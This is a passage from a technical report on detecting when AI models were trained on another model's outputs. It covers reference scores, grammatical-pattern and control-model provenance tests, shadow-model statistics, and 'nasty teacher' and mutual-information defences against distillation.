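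The clearest result was for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. With the preview version from November 2024 as the reference, R1 ranked first on both sets of questions by a wide margin. R1 came out in January 2025, between the two releases, so Alibaba could have used its outputs. The preview is also closely related to QwQ-32B, as the method requires. But both QwQ-32B and R1 write long chains of reasoning, and a model can rank higher merely because the suspect came to resemble it. R1 could therefore have ranked first even if Alibaba had trained QwQ-32B in a similar way without using R1's answers.

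For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller model that predates DeepSeek's work on reasoning. The measured change from the reference to R1 therefore reflects everything DeepSeek did in between, including any training that taught R1 to reason without outside help.

Rawat and colleagues looked for more specific evidence in o1's typography. They scored each o1 answer twice, once as written and once with special characters replaced by codes, such as "\u2022" for a bullet point. The replacement should lower a model's score more, relative to its reference, if the model has learned o1's typographic habits. The gaps were 0.057 to 0.073 nats per token for four students they had trained on o1's outputs, and −0.073 to 0.037 for nine models with no known link to o1.

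R1's gap was 0.937, more than ten times that of any known student of o1. A gap this large is hard to interpret as just a stronger version of the same effect. The known students and the unrelated models had fairly close references, whereas R1 and DeepSeek-MoE-16B differ in many ways that could affect how they handle special characters. Rawat and colleagues treated the typographic test as a cue, not as standalone evidence.

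DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek didn't publish the training data with the paper, so outsiders can't check this claim directly.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are the weakest. No earlier model in the family was available, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, and o1 ranked low. Rawat and colleagues warned that this rank was probably too low because OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning. They suggested that GPT-OSS, R1 and QwQ may all show the influence of o1, which OpenAI was free to use in training its own models.

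The choice of reference model can greatly affect the result. The typographic gap for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B may share whatever GPT-OSS-120B learned from o1, which would shrink the gap. GPT-2 XL is so old that almost any modern model would differ from it greatly, so neither number is a reliable estimate of o1's influence.

### Finding the teacher from text alone

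The reference score requires probabilities from the suspect and from an earlier version of it. If the suspect is a commercial service, the auditor may have neither. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) instead tried to identify the teacher from the grammar of the suspect's text.

The method replaces each word with its part of speech and looks for recurring sequences. "Let me start" and "let me try" both become verb, pronoun, verb. A student model may learn these patterns from its teacher and use them on new topics. Because many different sentences share the same sequence, the sequences summarize the output distribution only coarsely, but they also recur often enough to count in a few hundred replies.

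Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 students on answers from five teachers: two Llama models, Mistral, Mixtral and Gemma. They trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' text, then tested it on the students' text. They also tested a classifier based on sequences of up to four actual words, and one using BERT, an older language model. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

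| Task | Grammatical patterns | Word sequences | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 60% | 58% | 46% |
| Medical summaries | 71% | 68% | 55% |
| Film-review summaries | 54% | 44% | 40% |
| Common-sense questions | 69% | 56% | 44% |
| Science questions | 51% | 48% | 38% |
| Questions about quantities and relationships | 59% | 50% | 35% |
| General instructions | 55% | 56% | 51% |

Grammar was the best guide to a student's teacher on six of the seven tasks, though often only slightly better than word sequences. Two simpler methods gave results close to chance: measuring how similar a student's text was to each teacher's, and checking which teacher assigned the student's text the highest probability. Gemma, for example, assigned low probabilities to summaries by its own student.

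Wadhwa and colleagues wrote that the practical value of accuracies at this level was unclear. The students were small and specialised, and the classifier must always choose one of the five teachers. Jang and colleagues later applied the classifier to the twelve models descended from R1's students, combining its predictions for 200 replies from each. It identified R1 for nine of the twelve on each set of maths questions but for only one on each set of conversations. Combining more replies doesn't help if the classifier picks the wrong model for most of them.

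Jang and colleagues' own method, SCOUT, also uses grammatical patterns but needs no classifier. It builds a profile of each candidate by averaging the pattern counts over all the candidate's answers. It drops the 15% of patterns that the candidates use at the most similar rates, then measures the suspect's distance from each profile. Finally, it compares each distance with the other candidates' distances from the same profile. This comparison serves a similar purpose to the reference model, since a candidate with an ordinary style will be fairly close to every model.

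SCOUT identified R1 for all twelve models on all four sets of questions. In the yes-or-no test, it detected 18 of the 19 maths students and 15 of the 19 conversation students, with no false accusations when the teacher was missing. The conversation result was sensitive to the percentage of patterns dropped. On OASST1, dropping 10% or 15% gave 12 correct answers out of 12, dropping 5% gave five, and dropping none or 25% gave one. An auditor facing a new kind of text wouldn't know in advance which percentage to drop.

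Methods that used only text also did poorly at separating closely related models. Jang and colleagues took seven models that had learned from R1 and, for each, added the other six as candidate teachers. SCOUT and the classifier from Wadhwa and colleagues each identified R1 as the teacher of only one of the seven. The reference score still identified R1 for six. It had an advantage because it measured how each suspect had changed from the model before distillation, whereas the text methods relied on outputs that were similar across all seven.

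A copier can also disguise the source by training the student on a different model's answers afterwards. Jang and colleagues gave 18 students a second round of 1,000 answers from a new teacher. After the first 200 answers, the reference score identified the new teacher for 14 students and SCOUT for 17. By the end of the round, removing the new teacher from the list no longer helped SCOUT find the original. It ranked the original first for six of the 18 students, no better than guessing. In a related experiment, switching to a weaker teacher lowered the students' accuracy on two maths tests by about 10 and 14 percentage points, while switching to a stronger one raised it by about 14 on both. A copier with another good model to learn from can therefore disguise the source without making the student worse.

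## Deciding when similar outputs are evidence of copying

No fixed level of divergence proves copying, because independently developed models can also produce similar outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared how small language models trained from scratch continued the same unfinished sentences. On average, a pair of models picked the same next token 33% of the time, but two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 did so 64% of the time. An auditor who treated 50% agreement as proof of copying would wrongly conclude that one GPT-2 model was a copy of the other.

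Much of the similarity between models' outputs comes from overlapping training data, questions with one obvious answer, and shared architectures. In image classifiers, sharing an architecture can increase similarity more than weak distillation does. Fitting a threshold to known copies doesn't solve this problem, since the threshold in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* worked much less well on models it had not been fitted to.

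An auditor needs to know how similar the suspect model would have been to the teacher without copying. Auditors can rarely retrain the suspect, so they compare it with substitutes. These are either control models, which already exist and have no connection to the teacher, or shadow models, which the auditors train themselves.

### Comparing a suspect with control models

Nikolić and colleagues wanted to tell whether someone had made a suspect model by modifying a published one, usually by fine-tuning it. Their auditor sends both models thousands of incomplete sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", and records each model's most likely next token. The similarity between the claimed parent f and the suspect g is the share of the T prompts on which those tokens match:

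μ = (1/T) Σ_j 1[f(x_j) = g(x_j)]

The bracket is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. If a service returns only sampled text, the auditor can repeat each prompt and take the most common reply.

This agreement rate is directly related to total variation. A model that always returns its most likely token in effect gives that token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. If two such models return the same token, the total variation between them is 0. If they return different tokens, it is ½(1 + 1) = 1. The average over all prompts is therefore the share on which the models disagree:

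average TV = 1 − μ

The two GPT-2 models agreed on 64% of prompts, so the average TV between their returned tokens was 0.36. Models' full distributions can be much closer or further apart than their returned tokens suggest. In the dog example, the teacher and the hesitant student both answer "dog", so they count as identical, although the TV between their full distributions is 0.30. Two models that put 51% and 49% on the same two tokens, but in opposite orders, count as completely different, although their full distributions have a TV of only 0.02.

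The auditor next measures how often the suspect agrees with each control model. Good controls resemble the claimed parent in purpose and ability, but the suspect must not descend from any of them. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the claimed parent no more often than with the control. A standard two-proportion z-test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor concludes that the suspect derives from the claimed parent only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control.

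Making more comparisons raises the probability of getting a low p-value by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With nine controls and an overall limit of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/9 ≈ 0.0056, the next no higher than 0.05/8, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The largest p-value comes from the control that agrees with the suspect most often, and this comparison usually decides the result.

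### How well the control test worked

Nikolić and colleagues collected over 600 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and built two benchmarks. Bench-A had ten popular models with one to four billion parameters and 100 fine-tuned versions of them. Bench-B had 57 smaller models, 383 derived from them and 148 with no known relationship to any other. The auditor didn't know the parent, so the test picked the original model most similar to the one being tested and checked whether it was significantly more similar than all the other originals.

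The table gives precision, the share of positive results that named the right parent, and recall, the share of derived models whose parent the test found:

| Prompts per model | Precision, Bench-A | Recall, Bench-A | Precision, Bench-B | Recall, Bench-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Nikolić and colleagues reported 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall with 3,000 prompts. Some of the errors in Bench-B may be due to wrong labels, because the researchers inferred a model's parent from model names, descriptions and similar weights when developers had not declared one.

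The controls were all the original models in the benchmark, rather than a set chosen for each suspect. Precision depended heavily on the number and variety of controls. With four picked at random, it fell to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B, which included specialised models for tasks such as medicine and coding. If all the controls are general models, two unrelated coding models will look unusually similar just because both write code. Conversely, a real copy can be missed if a control is itself derived from the claimed parent, because the suspect may then agree with both about equally often.

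Precision fell as the number of prompts rose, although more data usually makes a statistical test more reliable. Suppose a suspect model agrees with one model on 48% of prompts and with the next closest model on 46%. The p-value for this gap is 0.19 with 1,000 prompts, 0.06 with 3,000 and 0.002 with 10,000. The larger samples give stronger evidence that the gap is real, but they don't show whether fine-tuning or similar training data caused it.

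The 5% limit therefore covers only the chance involved in choosing the prompts, not the share of independent models that the test wrongly flags. Only testing many independent models can show whether others would have the same gap. The typographic test for OpenAI's o1 in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* had the same problem. Three of the nine control models, all from Google's Gemma 3 family, gave statistically significant results despite their smaller gaps.

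### Why this test doesn't suit students trained on outputs

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights and usually keeps most of the parent's behavior. A student trained only on a teacher's answers starts from a different model, and its outputs on random sentence fragments will probably still match that model's most often. For example, DeepSeek built some of R1's students from Llama models, so a test of this kind might correctly identify Llama as the parent but provide no evidence about R1. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the person who modified the model did not know about the test and had not tried to evade it.

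*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the use of controls to detecting distillation. The suspect and several reference models answer the same questions, and the teacher scores all the answers. If the suspect learned from the teacher, its answers should score higher than the references'. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score differences by size, then checks whether they favor the suspect more consistently than chance would explain.

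This test averages the teacher's log-probabilities over the suspect's answers, so the score depends on the suspect's entropy as well as its reverse KL from the teacher. A suspect that writes more predictable text than the references could score higher without having learned from the teacher. The Wilcoxon test also assumes that the differences are independent, which is doubtful if many questions are alike.

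### Training models with and without the teacher's outputs

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) used shadow models to test directly for distillation. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all the shadows and suspects began as Llama-3.2-3B. They trained 50 shadows on the teacher's written reasoning and 50 on reference answers that did not come from the teacher. Each shadow learned from a random half of the same 500 questions. Both groups had the same starting model and training procedure, so these could not explain a difference between the groups.

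To score a model, the auditor gives it the teacher's reasoning for each question and records the average log-probability it assigns to the tokens in that reasoning. Chen and Du also tried the model's average entropy and the share of positions where its most likely token matched the teacher's. They classed the token match as suitable for services that return only text, although the auditor must still be able to have the suspect model continue the teacher's text from any chosen point, which many services don't allow.

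Some reasoning is easy for any model to predict, so the auditor compares each score with the shadows' scores on the same question. The auditor fits one normal curve to the scores of the distilled shadows and another to those of the independent shadows. For question i, the log-likelihood ratio is

λ_i = log [ density of the suspect's score under the distilled curve / density under the independent curve ]

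Suppose the distilled shadow models average −0.50 on a question and the independent ones −0.55, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. A suspect that scores −0.48 has a log-likelihood ratio of (0.07² − 0.02²) / (2 × 0.10²) = 0.225. Its score is about 1.25 times as likely under the distilled curve as under the independent one, which is very weak evidence of copying.

The auditor then adds the ratios for all 500 questions to get a single total, Λ. Each shadow gets a total too, using curves fitted without that shadow. The p-value depends on how many of the M independent shadows score at least as high as the suspect:

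p = (1 + number of independent shadows with Λ ≥ the suspect's Λ) / (M + 1)

The total over all 500 questions completely separated distilled models from independent ones, with an AUC of 1.00 for all three measures. Chen and Du used the AUC to measure the probability that a randomly chosen distilled model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On single questions, the AUC was 0.67 for log-probability and entropy and 0.64 for matching tokens. A single-question threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of independent cases correctly flagged only 7–10% of distilled ones.

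### Why adding weak evidence works

On a single question, the distilled models' average is higher than the other models' by an amount that is small compared with the random variation between models. With N independent and equally informative questions, this difference grows N times, but the standard deviation grows only √N times. The difference relative to the standard deviation is therefore about 22 times as large with 500 questions as with one.

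The calculation changes if the questions are correlated. An independent model might number its steps or define its terms in the same way as the teacher. That habit would raise its score on hundreds of questions at once, so each new question would partly repeat the same evidence. If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then N questions are worth only this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

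The next table starts from an AUC of 0.67 on one question and assumes that both groups follow normal curves with the same spread:

| Questions | AUC, independent questions | AUC, correlation of 0.01 | AUC, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

At a correlation of 0.1, 500 questions provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones, and adding more would not raise the AUC much above 0.92. An auditor gains more from varied questions than from a longer list of similar ones.

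The p-value can still be valid when questions are correlated, because the shadows' totals are affected by the same correlations. But Chen and Du's independent shadows were unusually alike, differing mainly in which half of the questions they were trained on. Models from different companies differ in ways that affect every answer, so their totals would probably vary much more.

### The smallest possible p-value

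With M independent shadows, the p-value can't fall below 1/(M + 1), even if the suspect scores higher than all of them. An innocent suspect trained in the same way as the shadows is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(M + 1). The minimum p-value is 0.167 with five shadows, 0.048 with 20 and 0.020 with 50. A suspect that beats the best of 50 shadows by a large margin gets the same p-value as one that barely beats it.

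Chen and Du also estimated a false positive rate of 2%, but this number comes from the size of the pool. They tested each independent shadow against a threshold set without it. If the threshold is the highest score among the remaining shadows, only the top-scoring shadow will exceed it, so the estimated rate for M shadows is always 1/M. Their estimates follow this pattern, at 20% for five shadows, 10% for ten and 2% for 50. The lack of overlap between the scores of copies and independent models is better evidence that the test works. Still, if none of 50 independent models scores as high as a copy, the true share that would could be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level.

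Chen and Du adapted a likelihood-ratio method that Carlini, Chien and colleagues developed for membership inference in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). Carlini and colleagues argued that researchers should judge such tests by how many true cases they catch at false positive rates of 0.1% or less. A p-value of 0.001 would take at least 999 independent shadow models. Training that many models would be expensive at 3 billion parameters and impractical at the size of the largest commercial models.

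### When the suspect's training is unknown

Chen and Du assumed that the audit questions came from the suspect's training data. A developer could take them from its records of the questions that a suspected copier sent. This would connect the evidence from the accounts to the suspect model, but the records don't show which answers the copier kept for training. If the copier discarded most of them, or the developer identified the wrong accounts, the test could miss a copy.

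The experiment also assumed that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the auditor. A real developer may start from a stronger model, train on far more data and then use reinforcement learning. A strong independent model might predict the teacher's correct reasoning better than any small independent shadow, and the test would flag it as a copy. The independent shadows also learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the test can distinguish a student of Qwen from a student of another reasoning model.

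A copier can also change the training text. In an experiment with 20 shadows in each group, Chen and Du trained suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. The suspects' totals fell when the teacher wrote the paraphrases and fell further when Mistral, a different model, wrote them. All the suspects still scored above every independent shadow, so the test flagged them at the 0.05 level, but their totals now lay in the gap between the independent and distilled shadows. Training the distilled shadows on paraphrases too restored a clear separation. To do this, an auditor would have to guess that the copier had paraphrased the text, and preferably how. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* notes that a test might identify either model as the teacher after one rewrites the other's answers, but its experiments did not address this problem.

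Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an auditor can't state a false positive rate without knowing how the suspect model would have behaved if it hadn't been trained on the disputed data. For a commercial model, outsiders know neither the full training set nor the exact procedure, and retraining would cost too much. The paper is about tests for whether a model was trained on particular texts, but the same problem affects copying tests that use shadow models, which the auditor trains for comparison. A p-value from such a test measures how unusual the suspect is among models trained by the auditor's procedure, which may differ greatly from the suspect's.

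Zhang and colleagues propose planning the test before any copying takes place. Suppose a developer picks one of 1,000 equally plausible strings at random and includes only that one in its answers. A suspect model that didn't learn from those answers has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning that string the highest probability of all 1,000, however it was made. Because the developer made the random choice itself, it doesn't need to model how innocent companies train. *Watermark Basins* (2026) applies a similar idea to a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, in the teacher's text. In a check of 100 secret keys against 65 combinations of model and temperature with no link to the teacher, the false positive rates matched the intended ones. Neither approach helps a developer whose past answers contained no such marks.

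### How many flagged models are really copies

Even an accurate false positive rate doesn't give the probability that a flagged model is not a copy. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models, of which 50 are copies. The test flags all 50 and has a false positive rate of 2%, so it also flags 19 of the other 950. About 28% of the 69 flagged models are therefore not copies.

The result depends heavily on how common copying is:

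| Copies among 1,000 models | Flags that are right, 2% false positive rate | Flags that are right, 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 98% |
| 500 | 98% | 99.9% |

Benchmarks usually contain a much higher proportion of copies than an auditor would meet in practice, which raises the precision measured on them. Every suspect in Bench-A was derived from one of the original models, as were 383 of the 531 suspects in Bench-B. With 2,000 prompts, the test's precision and recall on Bench-B imply about 295 correct results and 26 wrong ones. Some of the wrong results probably matched a derived model to the wrong parent. But if all 26 were flags on the 148 independent models, the test flagged about one independent model in six. At that rate, most of its flags could be wrong in a collection where only one model in 20 was derived.

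Other evidence can make a flag much more reliable. In the example, the odds that a model is a copy are 1 to 19 before the test and about 2.6 to 1 after the test flags it. If copiers are 20 times as likely as innocent developers to have suspicious traffic in their account records, finding such traffic raises the odds to about 53 to 1, or a 98% probability. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent. Repeating the same test with new questions adds much less, because an innocent model that resembles the teacher would probably be flagged again.

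The chance of a false positive also grows when an auditor checks one suspect model against many possible sources. With a 5% false positive rate and 50 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 92%. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the auditor could require a p-value of 0.001 for each source, but 50 shadow models are too few to produce a p-value that small.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test all the candidates together instead of separately. Like Nikolić and colleagues, they look for the models a suspect was adapted from. Their null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally far from the suspect. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the distances among the candidates to see how close the nearest one would be by chance. If the real nearest candidate is significantly closer, the auditor adds it to a list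 of likely ancestors, removes it from the pool and repeats the test. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

Qiu and colleagues suggest using the p-value from the first round as a "non-infringement score". On average, it was above 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestor of the suspect and close to zero when it did. A high score is reassuring, but it isn't the probability that the suspect is innocent. If the null hypothesis were true and the p-values accurate, innocent models' scores would average 0.5. Unrelated candidates are also rarely equally far from a suspect, since some share more of its training data than others.

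### Learning from a teacher indirectly

A test may correctly detect traces of the teacher in a suspect model's outputs even if the suspect's developer never queried the teacher. People post AI answers online, and other developers collect those pages as training data. DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained the base model behind R1 only on web pages and e-books, and that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model may have learned from other models this way, but said it had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of that training. This is DeepSeek's own account, and it covers only the base model.

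Influence can also pass through published datasets and other models. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, used an AI agent to trace the documented origins of four language-model releases. They found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. They traced the fine-tuning data of a model called DR Tulu to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another project, ScholarQA. Some developers did not know about dependencies of their own models. The true number of dependencies is probably higher, since the search covered only what developers had disclosed.

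Zhang and colleagues described how a model that had never seen the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to their text than to the same text with the hero renamed Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews, articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had been trained on the books. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found in experiments that tests for training data often flagged examples that merely resembled the ones a model had learned from, which would give an accused developer grounds to challenge the result.

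Two models can also become similar by learning from the same teacher. Suppose models A and B begin far apart and each moves three quarters of the way towards a shared teacher:

| Model | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared teacher | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| A before training | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| B before training | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| A after training | 0.400 | 0.425 | 0.175 |
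| B after training | 0.275 | 0.425 | 0.300 |

When models A and B both learn from the same teacher, KL(A‖B) falls from 0.698 to 0.056 nats, even though neither model learns from the other. Comparing B with its earlier version doesn't solve the problem, because B moved almost as far towards the trained version of A (0.326 nats by the reference score) as towards the shared teacher (0.334 nats). If A's owner tests B without including the shared teacher, A will look like the source.

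An auditor can reduce this risk by including likely shared teachers among the candidates and by using controls that learned from the same public datasets. Release dates can also rule out some routes. A watermark doesn't solve the problem by itself, because marked answers that users post online can end up in a rival's training data. It would be stronger evidence if the rival's model reproduced a random string that the developer had shown only to the suspected accounts, provided nobody had published the answers containing it.

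## Training a model so that its outputs teach badly

A test detects copying only after it has happened. A developer can also try to make copying less worthwhile in advance, by training the teacher so that customers still get accurate answers but a student trained on its probabilities performs worse. The developer does this by including a divergence in the teacher's training loss, just as a copier includes one in the student's. The defence's effect depends on which distributions that divergence compares.

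### Moving a teacher away from its twin

In 2021, Ma and colleagues proposed the nasty teacher, an image classifier whose top answers are normal but whose other probabilities are misleading. They first trained an ordinary classifier and froze it. They then trained a second network, usually of the same design, with this loss:

L = CE(y, N) − ω τ² KL(N⁽ᵗ⁾‖A⁽ᵗ⁾)

N is the nasty teacher's output distribution at a temperature of 1, and N⁽ᵗ⁾ and A⁽ᵗ⁾ are the output distributions of the nasty teacher and its ordinary twin at a higher temperature, τ. The first term is the usual classification loss, which keeps the top answer correct. The second term has a minus sign, so training raises the divergence between the two networks' outputs. The weight ω sets how much that divergence counts.

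Suppose the ordinary twin is the four-class classifier from the start of this report, and the nasty teacher has swapped its scores for wolf and truck on the same photograph of a dog:

| Class | Twin, T = 1 | Nasty teacher, T = 1 | Twin, T = 4 | Nasty teacher, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 86.7% | 86.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Wolf | 11.7% | 0.03% | 28.7% | 6.4% |
| Cat | 1.6% | 1.6% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
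| Truck | 0.03% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

Both networks have a classification loss of 0.143, because both give dog the same probability. At a temperature of 4, the KL divergence between them is 0.335 nats. With ω = 0.004, the second term is 0.004 × 16 × 0.335 = 0.021, so the swap lowers the total loss to 0.122 without reducing accuracy.

KL(nasty‖twin) favours this kind of error because it weights each class by the nasty teacher's own probability. Truck therefore adds 0.431 nats, while wolf subtracts only 0.096. Training increases the divergence most by creating false peaks, which are high scores for classes that are unlikely under the twin. The reverse, KL(twin‖nasty), would mainly reward lowering the nasty teacher's probabilities for classes that are plausible under the twin, and that reward could grow without limit as those probabilities approached zero.

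Ma and colleagues used a temperature of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the harder CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. Good classifiers assign very little probability to wrong answers. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) found that the median total probability of all wrong classes was less than one in a million for a CIFAR-10 classifier and about 0.6% for a CIFAR-100 one. A high temperature makes these small probabilities large enough to affect the loss, and the factor τ² offsets the resulting fall in the divergence, as it does in the distillation loss. The weight ω was between 0.004 and 0.01. A larger weight harmed students more but also made the teacher less accurate.

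### What happened to the students

On CIFAR-100, a nasty ResNet-18 was 77.42% accurate, compared with 77.44% for its ordinary twin. Students trained on a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the true labels had these accuracies:

| Student | Labels only | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 79.03% | 74.81% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17% | 74.24% | 64.49% |
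| MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 73.11% | 3.45% |

Every student was less accurate when it learned from the nasty teacher than when it trained without a teacher. Even ResNet-50, a larger network than the teacher, fell from 78.12% to 74.28%. Nasty teachers also reduced accuracy for copiers who had no training images and synthesised their own. On CIFAR-100, their copies of a ResNet-34 were 65.67% accurate with a nasty teacher and 71.06% with an ordinary one.

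Other protected teachers lost more accuracy, up to 2.6 percentage points for a ResNeXt-29 on Tiny-ImageNet, although the paper's introduction gives a gap of less than 1%. Accuracy also doesn't measure all the harm to customers. Someone who uses the second-choice answer, or sends uncertain cases to a person to check, would get worse information from a teacher that confuses dogs with trucks.

Ma and colleagues suggested that small networks lost the most accuracy because they rely more on the teacher's guidance. That can't be the whole explanation, because ShuffleNetV2 is also small but lost only 7 percentage points, while MobileNetV2 lost 66. In a replication the following year, a plain convolutional network much weaker than either was 58.6% accurate with a nasty teacher and 58.4% without one. It learned from the teacher at a temperature of 4, while the other two used 20.

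MobileNetV2's accuracy of 3.45% is also too low to be the result of faithful copying. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1%, but a student that reproduced the nasty teacher exactly, including its false peaks, would score 77.42%. After softening, some false peaks are almost as high as the correct one, so a small error in the student's imitation can change its top answer. Some students' training also became unstable and never settled on a solution. The 66-point loss is therefore probably due more to the failure of one training procedure than to a lack of useful information in the teacher's outputs.

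### Why the outputs still held useful information

The nasty teacher's loss rewards outputs that differ from its twin's, even if they are just as informative. In the example, the nasty teacher gives the same information as its twin with two labels exchanged, and anyone who knew about the exchange could reverse it. Real nasty teachers distort their outputs in more complicated ways, but the KL term doesn't require those outputs to lose information. Ma and colleagues' plots suggested that the nasty network still grouped images by class much as an ordinary one does, and that most of the change was in its final layer.

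Researchers soon found ways to use the information that remained in the teacher's outputs. In 2021, *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* reduced the teacher's influence by passing its knowledge to only a shallow part of the student. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, kept the student's design but changed its training targets. One of their methods flattened the teacher's outputs much further, so that the false peaks stood out less, and combined them with the true labels. The other trained a sequence of networks, each trained to differ from the one before, and averaged their outputs. The false peaks were in different places in each network, so averaging weakened them, while real similarities between classes tended to recur.

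The table gives the results on CIFAR-100 with a nasty ResNet-18 as the teacher:

| Student | Labels only | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty teacher, flattened | Nasty teacher, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 58.4% | 62.4% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.9% | 72.8% | 3.2% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.4% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 74.0% | 75.2% |

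Both methods recovered most of the benefit of an ordinary teacher, and ShuffleNetV2 did better with the averaged outputs than with the ordinary teacher. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because Jandial and colleagues tried many settings for them but used fixed settings for ordinary distillation. Averaging several networks also tends to improve predictions by itself, which may explain why a student of a nasty teacher did better than a student of an ordinary one.

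Jandial and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the averaged outputs and the original teacher's. On CIFAR-100, it was 5.8 nats, compared with 14.6 for the nasty ResNet-18. That is still a large gap, so the students regained their accuracy without seeing outputs very close to the original teacher's.

The flattening method worked even when the copier had images but no true labels, raising ShuffleNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.4% to 74.2%. This was probably due in large part to the teacher's top answers. A nasty teacher's top answers must stay correct for its customers, so a copier can always collect them and use them as labels.

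Jandial and colleagues used their sequence of networks to strengthen the defence. A network from the middle of the sequence has more false peaks than the original nasty teacher, and ordinary distillation from it worked even less well. On CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2's accuracy fell to 54%, about nine percentage points lower than with the original nasty ResNet-50. The new teacher was 75.4% accurate, against 78.0% for an ordinary one. The published results don't include a test of this defence against the two methods that had defeated the original one.

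### Making all outputs for a class alike

Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, aimed to remove the information itself. They considered what a student can learn from a teacher's probabilities that it couldn't learn from the correct labels. Suppose a classifier gives these outputs for two photographs of dogs, one of which looks slightly like a wolf and the other slightly like a cat:

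| Output | Dog | Wolf | Cat | KL from the class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.037 |
| Second photograph | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.037 |
| Class average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |

The label is "dog" for both, so the extra information is the way each output differs from the average for dogs. Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures the size of this difference:

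I(X; Ŷ | Y) = E[ KL(q_x‖s_y) ]

X is the input, Y is its true class and Ŷ is a class drawn at random from the classifier's output distribution. q_x is the output distribution for an input x, and s_y is the average of the output distributions for all inputs whose true class is y. In the example, the CMI is 0.037 nats. It would be zero if the output for both photographs were (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), although the classifier would be just as accurate and confident.

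The CMI also limits how closely a student that knows only the true class of each photograph can imitate the teacher. Such a student has to give the same distribution for every photograph in a class, and the class average is the one with the lowest mean forward KL from the teacher. For this teacher, that minimum is the CMI, 0.037 nats.

Earlier work used the same quantity for the opposite purpose. *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) trained teachers to have a high CMI and found that their students' accuracy rose by up to 3.32%.

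A low CMI at a temperature of 1 is not enough, because a copier, like an auditor, can apply a higher temperature to the returned probabilities. Suppose a more confident classifier gives the two photographs (0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001) and (0.999, 0.0001, 0.0009):

| Temperature | CMI in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 0.0078 |
| 20 | 0.0009 |

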